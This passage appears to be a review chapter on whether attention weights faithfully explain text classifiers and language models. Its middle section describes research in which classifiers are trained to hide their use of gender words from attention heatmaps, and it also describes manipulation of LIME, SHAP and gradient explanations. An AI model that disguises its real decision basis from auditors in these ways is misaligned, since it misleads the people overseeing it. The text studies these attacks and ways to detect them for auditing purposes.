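Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence for a label is often spread over the document. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Similarly, a Yelp review that Yang and colleagues print calls the pork belly delicious and the cocktails tasty, promises a return visit and ends with "Highly recommend." If any one of these sentences were removed, the review would still be obviously positive.

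The effect of redundancy follows from the formula for the weighted sum. If we remove item i and rescale the other weights, a label's score changes by

αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (θ · c − θ · hᵢ)

where θ now holds the classifier's parameters for that label. The fraction grows with the attention weight. The bracket is the difference between the score of the whole document and the score that item i would give by itself. If every sentence pushes equally hard towards five stars, the bracket is zero, and removing any of them changes nothing, however large its weight.

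When no single sentence is necessary for the label, a label that stays the same after the most attended sentence is removed doesn't show that the model attended to the wrong one. Highlighting that sentence is still misleading, because readers will tend to think that the label depended on it. Serrano and Smith were surprised to find so much redundancy in documents that typically had ten sentences or fewer.

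Some of the redundancy may come from the network. The second encoder passes information between sentences, so a sentence's neighbours may still contain its information after its own vector is removed. The hierarchical design also works nearly as well without learned attention, so it is unlikely to depend heavily on any one weight. When Yang and colleagues replaced both rounds of attention with plain averages, accuracy fell only from 49.4% to 47.8% on IMDB and from 75.8% to 75.2% on Yahoo Answers.

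Any test that removes one item at a time can make evidence look unnecessary when the input contains the same fact elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this problem in models that answer questions about long documents from page images. When the input repeated the needed fact elsewhere, 76–94% of correct answers survived masking the region that annotators had marked as the source. For 41–56% of these questions, the answer survived masking that region alone but changed when every copy of the fact was masked. To detect redundant evidence, a test has to remove several items together.

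### Removing items until the label changes

In their second experiment, Serrano and Smith ranked a document's items by attention weight, removed them from the top down, and counted how many it took to change the label. If the ranking is good, the count should be small, because the items the decision depends on should all be near the top.

Ideally they would have compared each count with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label. Finding that set means trying every combination, which is already 65,535 combinations for a document of 16 sentences and is hopeless for hundreds of words. They used three other rankings as comparisons:

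- a random order
- a gradient order, which ranks items by how much the probability of the chosen label would rise if the item's attention weight rose slightly
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight

The gradient order ignores how large the attention weights are. It resembles ranking the words of the invented review by their effect per unit of weight, which puts "delighted" first. Ordering by the product of gradient and weight resembles ranking the words by their contribution. None of these rankings is guaranteed to find the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label. But if removing items in another order consistently changes the label with fewer removals, the attention order ranks the decisive items too low.

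Attention order often changed the label sooner than random order, so the weights carry some information about importance. Gradient order did much better. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, it needed fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of gradient and attention often needed slightly fewer removals than gradient order. Serrano and Smith left out documents whose label didn't change even after they removed everything.

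Serrano and Smith checked whether the orders differ only among items with tiny weights, which no reader of a heatmap would try to rank. They added up the original attention weights of the items removed to change the label. In most models, this total was lower by about 0.25 or more for the gradient and product orders than for the attention order. Those two orders had skipped items with substantial weight in favour of items with little, and still changed the label sooner.

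Attention does better when the test allows only one removal. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the item with the largest weight changed more labels than removing the item with the largest gradient. This is probably because, by the formula above, removing a vector has little effect if its weight is close to zero, even if the vector pushes strongly towards the label. Ranking items by the product of weight and gradient works better than ranking them by weight alone, since removing the top item changed more labels in all 24 models.

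Even the better rankings rarely identified a small set of words or sentences whose removal changed the label. In several combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the documents kept their label until nearly every item had been removed. This was most striking in the flat networks, which attend to hundreds of words. A heatmap of such a document may highlight three or four words even though the model would assign the same label without them.

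Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their experiment covers only text classification and the last attention layer, and that it counts an item as important only if removing it helps to overturn the chosen label. A large weight on a sentence that supports a different label would therefore count against attention, even though that sentence influenced the output. People who read a heatmap as the reasons for a decision also assume that important items support the chosen label, so the test is fair for that use.

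### What the encoder contributes

Among the flat networks, it took the most removals to change the labels of those with recurrent encoders. It took far fewer with encoders that saw only close neighbours, and the number fell steeply with no encoder. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words over many positions. The difference was weaker in the hierarchical networks, probably because a sentence and its close neighbours already make up much of a short document. Without an encoder, removal in attention order changed labels about as quickly as removal in gradient order, or more quickly, although ordering by the product of attention and gradient was still often the fastest.

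Later researchers have measured both the share of labels that change after one removal and the share of items that must be removed to change a label. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists both measures as tests of faithfulness. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* applied them to words in a stricter test, deleting each word from the text before the encoder read it. In ordinary models, deleting the most attended word changed 6.2% of labels with an LSTM and 4.8% with the transformer BERT. Changing a label by deleting words in attention order required removing an average of 56% of the words with the LSTM and 59% with BERT. Ordering the words by the product of attention weight and gradient reduced these averages to 44% and 52%.

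One result conflicts with Serrano and Smith's finding that attention order and gradient order perform about equally without an encoder. In a model that processes each word separately, attention order required removing 41% of the words and gradient order only 21%. The two results come from different texts, and the later figures average over two attention formulas, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

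In the same experiments, deleting the most attended word changed 16.7% of labels for single sentences from film reviews, which average 20 words, but only 3.0% for hospital discharge summaries of about 2,180 words. The survey treats a higher percentage as a sign of a more faithful explanation, but a long document also has more places where the same evidence can appear, so a percentage means little on its own. The measure is safer for comparing two ways of ranking words in the same texts than for comparing different sets of texts.

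### Larger units with the same kind of score

Eight of the 16 models with encoders attended to sentences in their last layer. In all eight, ranking those sentences by gradient beat ranking them by attention more often than the reverse. Attention weights on sentences therefore have the same weakness as attention weights on words. Showing readers whole sentences may make an explanation easier to follow, but using sentences instead of words does not by itself make an attention-based explanation faithful.

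Developers still use sentence weights as explanations. Tan and Kok (2025), in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*, adapted the hierarchical network to rate companies' risk from their annual reports. They argue that attention gives more accurate explanations than LIME or SHAP because it comes directly from the model's internal parameters. But the weights in Serrano and Smith's networks also came from inside the model, and they were not the best ranking. Tan and Kok also removed the most attended words and sentences and measured the effect on the model's performance. This test can show that the sentences are useful to the model, but it can't show that they matter most unless other sentences are also removed for comparison.

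Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, tested sentence attention in eight current language models that choose an answer from a fixed list. They divided each document into units, mostly sentences, and added up the attention that the final position in the prompt paid to each one. In seven of the models, the unit with the most attention matched evidence marked by human annotators on 16 to 24 percent of questions, compared with 10 percent for a randomly chosen unit. In the eighth model, it matched on 65 percent. When the units were ranked by how much deleting each one lowered the answer's probability, the top unit matched on 63 to 80 percent. These figures measure agreement with human annotators, so they are evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness, but they don't suggest that adding up attention over a sentence makes it a reliable guide.

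## A classifier that hides its use of gender from its attention weights

Serrano and Smith tested models whose developers had no reason to make the heatmaps look good, unlike a company that must show that its hiring software ignores gender. Researchers have used heatmaps to audit classifiers for their use of gender. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers, including a recurrent network with attention over words, to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr", then used the attention weights to look for other words that the network might be using as substitutes. After the deletions, "women" received larger weights for every occupation, and they concluded that the network was probably using it as a proxy for gender. They justified the method by saying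 that attention weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive".

An auditor who concludes that a model doesn't use gender because its attention heatmaps barely highlight gender words is assuming that words with little attention have little influence. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues tested this assumption in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) by training classifiers to give gender words almost no attention and checking whether the classifiers still used those words.

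### Telling physicians from surgeons

Pruthi and colleagues took the biographies of surgeons and of physicians who are not surgeons from the same collection. The two groups describe their work in similar words, but more than 80% of the surgeons are men. The researchers made gender even more predictive by cutting the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians to a tenth. After that, "Ms." was strong evidence that a biography belonged to a physician. Gender words make up 6.5% of the text.

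A bidirectional LSTM with attention classified 96.4% of the test biographies correctly. When Pruthi and colleagues made the gender words neutral and retrained the model, its accuracy was only 93.3%. The ordinary model must therefore use gender words for some of its decisions. The difference is about three percentage points, or roughly 156 of the 5,037 test biographies. Most of the others contain enough evidence without the gender words, so gender didn't necessarily affect every prediction.

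### The penalty

Training normally minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Pruthi and colleagues added a penalty R for attention to gender words:

L′ = L + R, where R = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the sum of the attention weights on all the gender words in the text, so 1 − A is the share left for the other words. λ sets how much low attention on the gender words counts relative to correct predictions. R is zero if the gender words get no attention, is about 0.69λ if they get half of it, and grows without limit as A approaches 1. The penalty depends only on the attention weights, so the model can avoid it and still use the information in the gender words.

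This model only has to keep its attention weights low on the listed words, so it can still give large weights to sensible words such as "medicine". The adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained, by contrast, had to produce weights that differed from another model's across the whole text.

The table shows the results with λ at 0.1. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention on gender words, ordinary training | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on gender words with penalty |
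|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word encoded separately | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| BERT, average of the attention heads | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| BERT, head with the most attention on gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | below 0.001 |

In the LSTM, attention on gender words fell from about half of the total to less than a thousandth, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model without access to those words could not reach that accuracy, so the penalised model must still be using them.

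BERT has two rows because each of its layers computes twelve sets of attention weights, one per attention head. Pruthi and colleagues looked at the weights from a special token at the start of the text to the other tokens, since the classifier uses that token's final vector. In the ordinary model, an average of 13.9% of each head's attention went to gender words, but for the highest head the figure was 99.7%. An auditor might check each head separately, so the researchers trained one version with a penalty on the average attention to gender words and another with a penalty on the highest head's attention to them. Both versions kept their accuracy.

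Four students at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations* (Habacker, Harrison and colleagues, 2021), averaging five runs with different random seeds. With λ at 0.1, the LSTM's attention on gender words fell from 44.1% to 3.7%, a smaller drop than in the original. With λ at 1, it fell to 0.015%, and accuracy was still 96.5%. The main finding holds, although the exact figure of 0.08% depends on the run.

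### Hiding a whole sentence

In another experiment, Pruthi and colleagues took sentences from film reviews and added to each one the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia page. In one example, praise for a film's action and acting comes before a sentence about the singer Helen Reddy. The model had to decide whether the review was positive, and the penalty covered more of the evidence this time, applying to every word of the review sentence. Without the review sentence, the LSTM was right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing.

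The ordinary LSTM gave the review sentence 77.7% of its attention and was right 76.9% of the time. With λ at 0.1, attention on the review fell to 0.04%, and this time accuracy also fell, to 60.6%. The penalised model still did better than guessing, so some information from the review reached the classifier, but much of it was lost.

BERT could use a whole sentence even when its final attention weights on that sentence were close to zero, so sentences are not always harder to hide than words. The highest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2% to below 0.01%, while accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.7%.

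The cause of the LSTM's drop is uncertain. Pruthi and colleagues suspected that the model was too small, but Habacker and colleagues made its word vectors up to four times as long and accuracy still fell. They suggest that the Wikipedia sentence has no other words the model could use, whereas a biography has plenty. This can't be the full explanation, because in a task where pronouns alone determined the correct label, the LSTM kept an accuracy of 100% with almost no attention on the pronouns. A recurrent network may pass on one simple fact, such as the subject's gender, more easily than the opinion expressed in a full sentence.

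The experiment also does not show whether weights on sentences are more reliable than weights on words, because the models still gave each word its own weight and the penalty covered a block of those weights. Testing this would require applying the same penalty to a network that computes one weight per sentence, such as the one Yang and colleagues built.

### How the information gets past the weights

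Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female according to the pronouns they contained, then tested how the penalised models still used those pronouns. After training, they set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The LSTM still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its encoder had already copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. The model that encodes each word separately cannot do this and had relied on the remaining attention, so its accuracy fell to about 50%.

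That simpler model had used the other route, which was to make word vectors longer. If training cuts a word's weight from 0.5 to 0.01 but makes its vector fifty times as long, the word still contributes the same amount to the output. The vectors for pronouns grew considerably during training in the simpler model, but not in the LSTM, where this was unnecessary.

Changing the pronoun in the text, before the encoder processes it, can expose both routes. Multiplying each weight by the effect of its vector would expose the long vectors but miss information that has moved to neighbouring words. Removing the pronoun's vector after the encoder has run, as Serrano and Smith did with the most attended items, would also miss that information, so someone using this test on the LSTM would wrongly conclude that the pronouns don't matter.

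Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the gender words and the rest of the text in every layer, so BERT must have used some other route. Only the special token could attend to both. Habacker and colleagues learned from Pruthi and colleagues that the penalty covered only the last of the twelve layers, so the special token had probably collected the information about gender in an earlier layer.

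In other tasks, the experimenters knew exactly which input each output depended on. One task was to reverse a sequence of random symbols. The model's attention on the correct input symbol was 94.1% with ordinary training and 0.01% with the penalty at λ = 1, but the penalised model still got 99.8% of the symbols right. Across these tasks, where the penalised models placed their attention varied with the random seed. Some placed it one or two positions away from the correct input, and others placed it all on the first position.

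### What people concluded from the heatmaps

Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the altered heatmaps would mislead people. They showed three graduate students, who did not know about the research, biographies with the predicted occupation and a heatmap. Each student saw 50 examples from each of three LSTMs: the ordinary model, an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the model with the penalty on gender words. All three models were about 96% accurate. For each example, the students judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated how much the highlighted words determined the model's predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

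| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Mean rating of the highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

The adversary's heatmaps usually showed all the weight on one uninformative word, and the students did not believe them. The penalised model's heatmaps highlighted words such as "medicine", and the students trusted them nearly as much as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00). With one rating per student, that gap is a one-point difference in one student's rating.

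The sample is tiny, which is why Habacker and colleagues decided not to repeat the study. We also can't score the students' answers as right or wrong, because nobody knows which predictions depended on gender. The students agreed almost perfectly, probably because they had only the highlighting to judge by and answered "yes" when it fell on a gender word. So the study shows that people reading a heatmap assume the model didn't use the pale words. An auditor who had only heatmaps would probably assume the same.

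### Does this matter for ordinary models?

The experiment shows that an auditor can't rely on a clean heatmap without knowing how the developer trained the model. It doesn't show that attention usually hides bias, because these models were built to mislead and may reveal little about models that nobody has tampered with. The ordinary LSTM gave half of its attention to gender words that made up 6.5% of the text, so a heatmap would have correctly shown an auditor that it used gender.

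In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary models that detect hate speech. They replaced words for one social group with words for another and measured how much the model's output changed. They then checked whether explanations gave the group words higher scores in the texts where the change was larger. Attention was a useful warning sign of racial bias in BERT, where the correlation between its scores and the size of the change was 0.62, the same as for ablation of single words. It was a poor one in Qwen3-4B, a newer language model, where the correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.27 for ablation and 0.32 for the best gradient scores.

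They also found that developers can make this warning sign less reliable without meaning to. They trained BERT models with a penalty on the scores of group words to make the models fairer. This often worked, perhaps because they chose the penalty's strength by measuring fairness, whereas Pruthi and colleagues looked for models that kept their accuracy. But attention became much worse at identifying the biased predictions that remained, especially when the penalty had been on attention itself, while ablation was hardly affected. A developer who penalises attention to gender words to make a model fairer may therefore get the same misleading heatmaps as one who wants to deceive.

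### Other explanations can be manipulated too

LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable, because the altered copies of the input that they rely on often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that detects these copies. It decides by race alone when the input looks real and by an irrelevant feature when the input looks altered. They tested it on tables of data about people, not on text. For records of criminal defendants in Florida, 100% of LIME's explanations and 84% of SHAP's no longer ranked race as the most important feature. The version built to fool SHAP also changed some real decisions, agreeing with a classifier that always decides by race in only 91% of cases.

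Gradient scores can also be manipulated. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows this on the same task of telling physicians from surgeons. The researchers merged a BERT classifier with a small second network that barely affects the output but has very large gradients on words such as "the" and "of". The merger moved the average gradient score of a gender pronoun from 15% above that of other words to 56% below, while accuracy fell only from 95.85% to 95.53%. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, still gave pronouns high scores. LIME and SHAP would not be affected either, since they don't use gradients. The paper recommends using several methods that are as different as possible, because it is unclear whether one model could distort the results of all of them.

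Attention is therefore not the only kind of explanation that can be manipulated, but it is unusually easy to manipulate. Pruthi and colleagues needed one extra term in the loss, while the other attacks needed a detector or a second network. Written explanations can also leave out a cue that the model used. A provider may not even have to change the model to mislead people. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the decision to change. Often several are valid, and a provider can choose the most flattering.

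Auditors can sometimes detect manipulation. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack on LIME and SHAP and reports that a quality measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. But the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that, under natural assumptions about an explanation method, the method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one for some datasets and classifiers.

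An auditor can avoid part of the problem by testing the model's decisions directly, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did alongside their analysis of attention. They removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other gender words, and found that 4.6% of the recurrent network's predictions changed. A penalty on attention can't lower that figure unless the model relies less on those words. The swap doesn't detect proxies for gender, and even without names and explicit gender words, a network could guess a person's gender correctly 68.2% of the time. To catch proxies as well, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often a classifier recognised men and women in the same occupation. A simpler classifier, which only recorded which words occurred in a biography, identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. This comparison needs no explanation method, but it can't show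 which words are responsible for the gap.

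## Attention in transformers and large language models

Most of the classifiers in these experiments have a single attention layer, so each text has one set of weights to display. The BERT classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and one head gave gender words far more attention than the average head did. An auditor would get quite different impressions of the same prediction from a heatmap of that head and a heatmap of the average. Nearly all current language models are transformers, as BERT is, and larger models have many more heads to choose from.

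### Many heads in many layers

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. In each head, every token's vector yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head compares its query with the key at every position j and turns the results into weights:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The layer combines the results of its heads, adds them to the vector already at position i (a residual connection), and passes the sum through another network that processes each position separately. The next layer does the same with the new vectors.

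A head therefore has a weight for every pair of positions. The standard BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 1.44 million weights for a text of 100 tokens. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, has 512 heads. Making a heatmap requires choosing a head, a layer or some average, and the position whose attention to display. Chen and colleagues averaged the last layer for their heatmaps of hospital notes.

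Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* how much the choice of attention head matters. They gave Phi-3.5-mini an account of a football game and asked about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals. Heads in layers 6 and 25 gave large weights to parts of the text that seem unrelated, and the average over all heads was highest on an apparently arbitrary token. Choosing the layer 19 head because its heatmap looks convincing would be selecting for plausibility.

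### Large weights on short vectors

Within a single head, the weights have the same weakness as in the one-layer classifiers, since each one multiplies a vector that the heatmap leaves out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is the value vector at position j after the head's last transformation. They propose measuring the length, or norm, of each whole term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone.

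The two measures gave very different results for BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, receives very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger, with a correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, while its weights are almost unrelated to how common a word is.

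They tested the method on translation, where people can mark which words correspond. In a German-to-English model, the best layer's weights gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, and using the norms instead reduced it to 25.0%. A standard alignment program scored 28.4%. The norm measures how much a position adds to a head's output better than the weight does, but it ignores direction. A long vector may push the model away from its final output or be cancelled by another vector.

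Large language models have an extreme version of the separator problem called the attention sink. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a very large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B the weight on the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2. The paper also cites earlier evidence that sinks persist in sequences of random tokens, so the meaning of the text cannot be the cause.

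One influential explanation, which *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes, starts from the rule that a head's weights must sum to 1. A head that finds nothing useful to collect still has to put its weight somewhere, and it can do so harmlessly on a token with a tiny value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives why this changes so little. The length of a weighted sum of vectors cannot exceed the weighted sum of their lengths:

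‖Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ‖vⱼ‖

Suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01, while the other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.1 and have value vectors of length 1. The sink adds at most 0.009 to the length of the output, while the other tokens together can add up to 0.1. A heatmap of the weights would still show the sink as nine times as important as all the other tokens combined.

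Leaving the first token out of the heatmap only partly solves this. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek-14B, some tokens behave normally up to layer 22 and then turn into sinks. These secondary sinks can appear anywhere in the generated text and are usually uninformative tokens, though not all models have them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) lists newer designs that reduce sinks, including gates that let a head scale down its output. A gate gives the head another way to add nothing, but a heatmap of the weights doesn't show the gate's effect.

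### Different weights with exactly the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that kept a classifier's output nearly constant. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that if a text is long enough, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same attention head output, and therefore the same final output.

The proof compares the number of attention weights with the number of equations they must satisfy. A value vector in BERT has 64 numbers. A new set of weights for one position must reproduce all 64 numbers of the weighted sum and must also sum to 1, which makes 65 equations. With 128 tokens there are 128 weights, so they can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the weighted sum. No weight may become negative, but softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change is always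 possible.

The proof does not show that the alternative weights differ much from the originals, and they may have to be similar when nearly all the weight is on one token. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the proof takes the weights as given and ignores how the model computes them from queries and keys, a step that limits which weights it can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to the altered weights in LSTMs. The objection is weaker here because the proof also shows that part of the actual weights may have no effect on the output, whether or not the model could have produced other weights.

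Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting that part and called the remainder effective attention. It is identical to the raw weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and resembles them less as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the peak on the separator token disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found with a different method. The drawback is that effective attention can contain negative weights, and nobody has settled how to interpret them.

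Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to remove this drawback with a slightly different subtraction that keeps the sum of the weights at 1. They call the result efficient attention, but their proof that it never contains negative weights is wrong. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 10 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method produces weights of about 0.55, 0.49 and −0.04. Both sets of weights give the same weighted sum, 0.11.

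A more basic problem is that the first token in the example still has the largest weight after the repair, even though its value is 0 and it contributes nothing. Efficient attention is one of many sets of weights that give the same output, and it need not highlight the tokens that mattered. Naim and Asher tested it on small classifiers like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter, not on transformers. Predictions hardly changed when they substituted the new weights, but they also report that these weights are close to uniform, so a heatmap of them would not highlight much.

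### Tracing the weights back to words

Even perfect attention weights for one layer would apply to that layer's vectors, which already mix information from many words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT comes from the token at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. For about 30% of the vectors in the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the token at the vector's own position.

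However, Brunner and colleagues could still use a simple learned transformation to identify which token in the sentence a last-layer vector came from, with 93% accuracy. The word shown at a position in a heatmap is therefore usually the one the vector started from, but most of the vector's content may come from elsewhere.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to undo the mixing by following the weights back through the layers. In their first method, attention rollout, they average the heads in each layer into one matrix W of weights and mix in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, which carries each vector forward unchanged:

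A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. If a vector in layer 2 takes 0.6 of its content from position B, and B took 0.5 of its content from the word "key" in layer 1, then 0.3 of the vector's content comes from "key" through B. Rollout adds up the shares from all such paths. The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the final vector.

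They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the output. The table gives the average rank correlation between these effects and the attention scores from three of the layers.

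| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tracing the weights back made the last layer far more informative, but the improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, an ordinary pretrained model. When DistilBERT classified film reviews, the last layer's correlation with gradient scores was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

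Rollout uses only the weights, so it still ignores the lengths of the vectors and the networks between the attention layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also produces its scores regardless of which class the model favours, so the same heatmap would have to explain either label. In generative models, each token can attend only to earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that this biases rollout towards the start of the text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model answering questions and reported a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that alters the attention and measures the effect on the output. Researchers still use rollout, but some interpret it more cautiously. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a summary of how attention passes information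 along, not as an exact account of how the model's vectors change.

### Training models to have more readable attention

Other researchers have changed the model itself to make its attention weights easier to interpret. Sparse attention, for example, replaces softmax with a function that can set most weights to exactly zero, leaving only a few coloured words in the heatmap. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on LSTMs and transformers and found no sign that it singles out the influential words. On IMDb film reviews, attention agreed less with gradient and leave-one-out scores as they made it sparser. Few vectors receive weight in a sparse model, but each can still contain information from many words, and the researchers suspect that sparsity just changes how the model spreads information.

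The method that multiplies each contextual vector by a fixed score for its word had mixed results. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* reports that deleting the most attended word changed 5.4% of labels in ordinary models with dot-product attention, but only 4.3–4.8% in the modified ones. When words were ranked by attention weight times gradient, the figure was 8.2% in the ordinary models and up to 12.6% in the modified ones. The learned word scores probably capture some of the information that the attention weights would otherwise carry, so the weights alone reveal less. Here too, the raw weights were useful only when combined with a measure of their effect on the output.

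### Learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that no fixed formula will turn attention into an explanation for every model. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), uses ablation to learn which heads are informative. It is meant for generative models and scores what they call sources, which are tokens, sentences or passages in the text the model was given.

For each source s, AT2 adds up the attention that its tokens receive in head h of layer ℓ and averages the total over the tokens of the generated sentence. It does this for every head separately. The score of the source is a weighted sum of the results:

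score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × attention of head (ℓ, h) to s

AT2 learns only the coefficients θ, one per head. If a head always puts its attention weight on a sink, its coefficient can shrink towards zero. Plain averaging gives every head the same coefficient, and training starts from these equal coefficients.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ablated each one 32 times, removing each source with probability one half. They blocked the removed tokens in all heads and layers so that no information from them could reach other positions. In Serrano and Smith's experiments it still could, because they removed a vector only after the encoder had run. After each ablation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They then adjusted θ so that the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked these probabilities as closely as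 possible. The coefficients stay fixed afterwards, so a new answer needs no ablations.

Two measures show whether such scores are any good. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer Y after removing the k sources with the highest scores:

log p(Y | full text) − log p(Y | text without the top k sources)

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its natural logarithm drops by about 2.3. A larger drop means the method found sources the answer depended on. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also tests the rest of the ranking. It is the rank correlation, across many random ablations, between the actual probabilities and predictions made by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. A method can produce a large drop by finding a few important sentences, but it needs sensible scores for every sentence to get a high LDS.

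Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on news summaries and three question-answering collections with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also used it to trace the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to its intermediate thoughts. On both measures, AT2 consistently beat the plain average of all heads and a gradient score. It performed about as well as the ContextCite approach, which ablates every new example many times, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. AT2's coefficients worked nearly as well when the training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task at hand.

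AT2 learned its coefficients on single tokens but also worked for whole sentences. It improved on plain averaging for both tokens and sentences, so the improvement came from the better score and not from showing larger pieces of text.

The location of the useful heads varied between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly. A rule such as "use the last layer" would therefore not have worked for all three, and a developer has to learn new coefficients for each model.

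Training AT2 takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but scoring an answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. The comparison method needs at least 32 runs per answer for similar quality, so AT2 uses less compute overall after roughly 2,000 answers. On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant to the question, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than selecting passages by average attention or by 32 ablations.

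AT2 learned from ablations, and both measures also score it by ablation, so its success shows that attention can predict the effect of removing text. It doesn't restore the old reading of heatmaps. Finding which heads to use for the prediction takes thousands of ablations. And because the total score is a plain sum, AT2 can't represent two sentences that matter only together, or two copies of a fact that matter only if both are removed.

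### Moving attention in generative models

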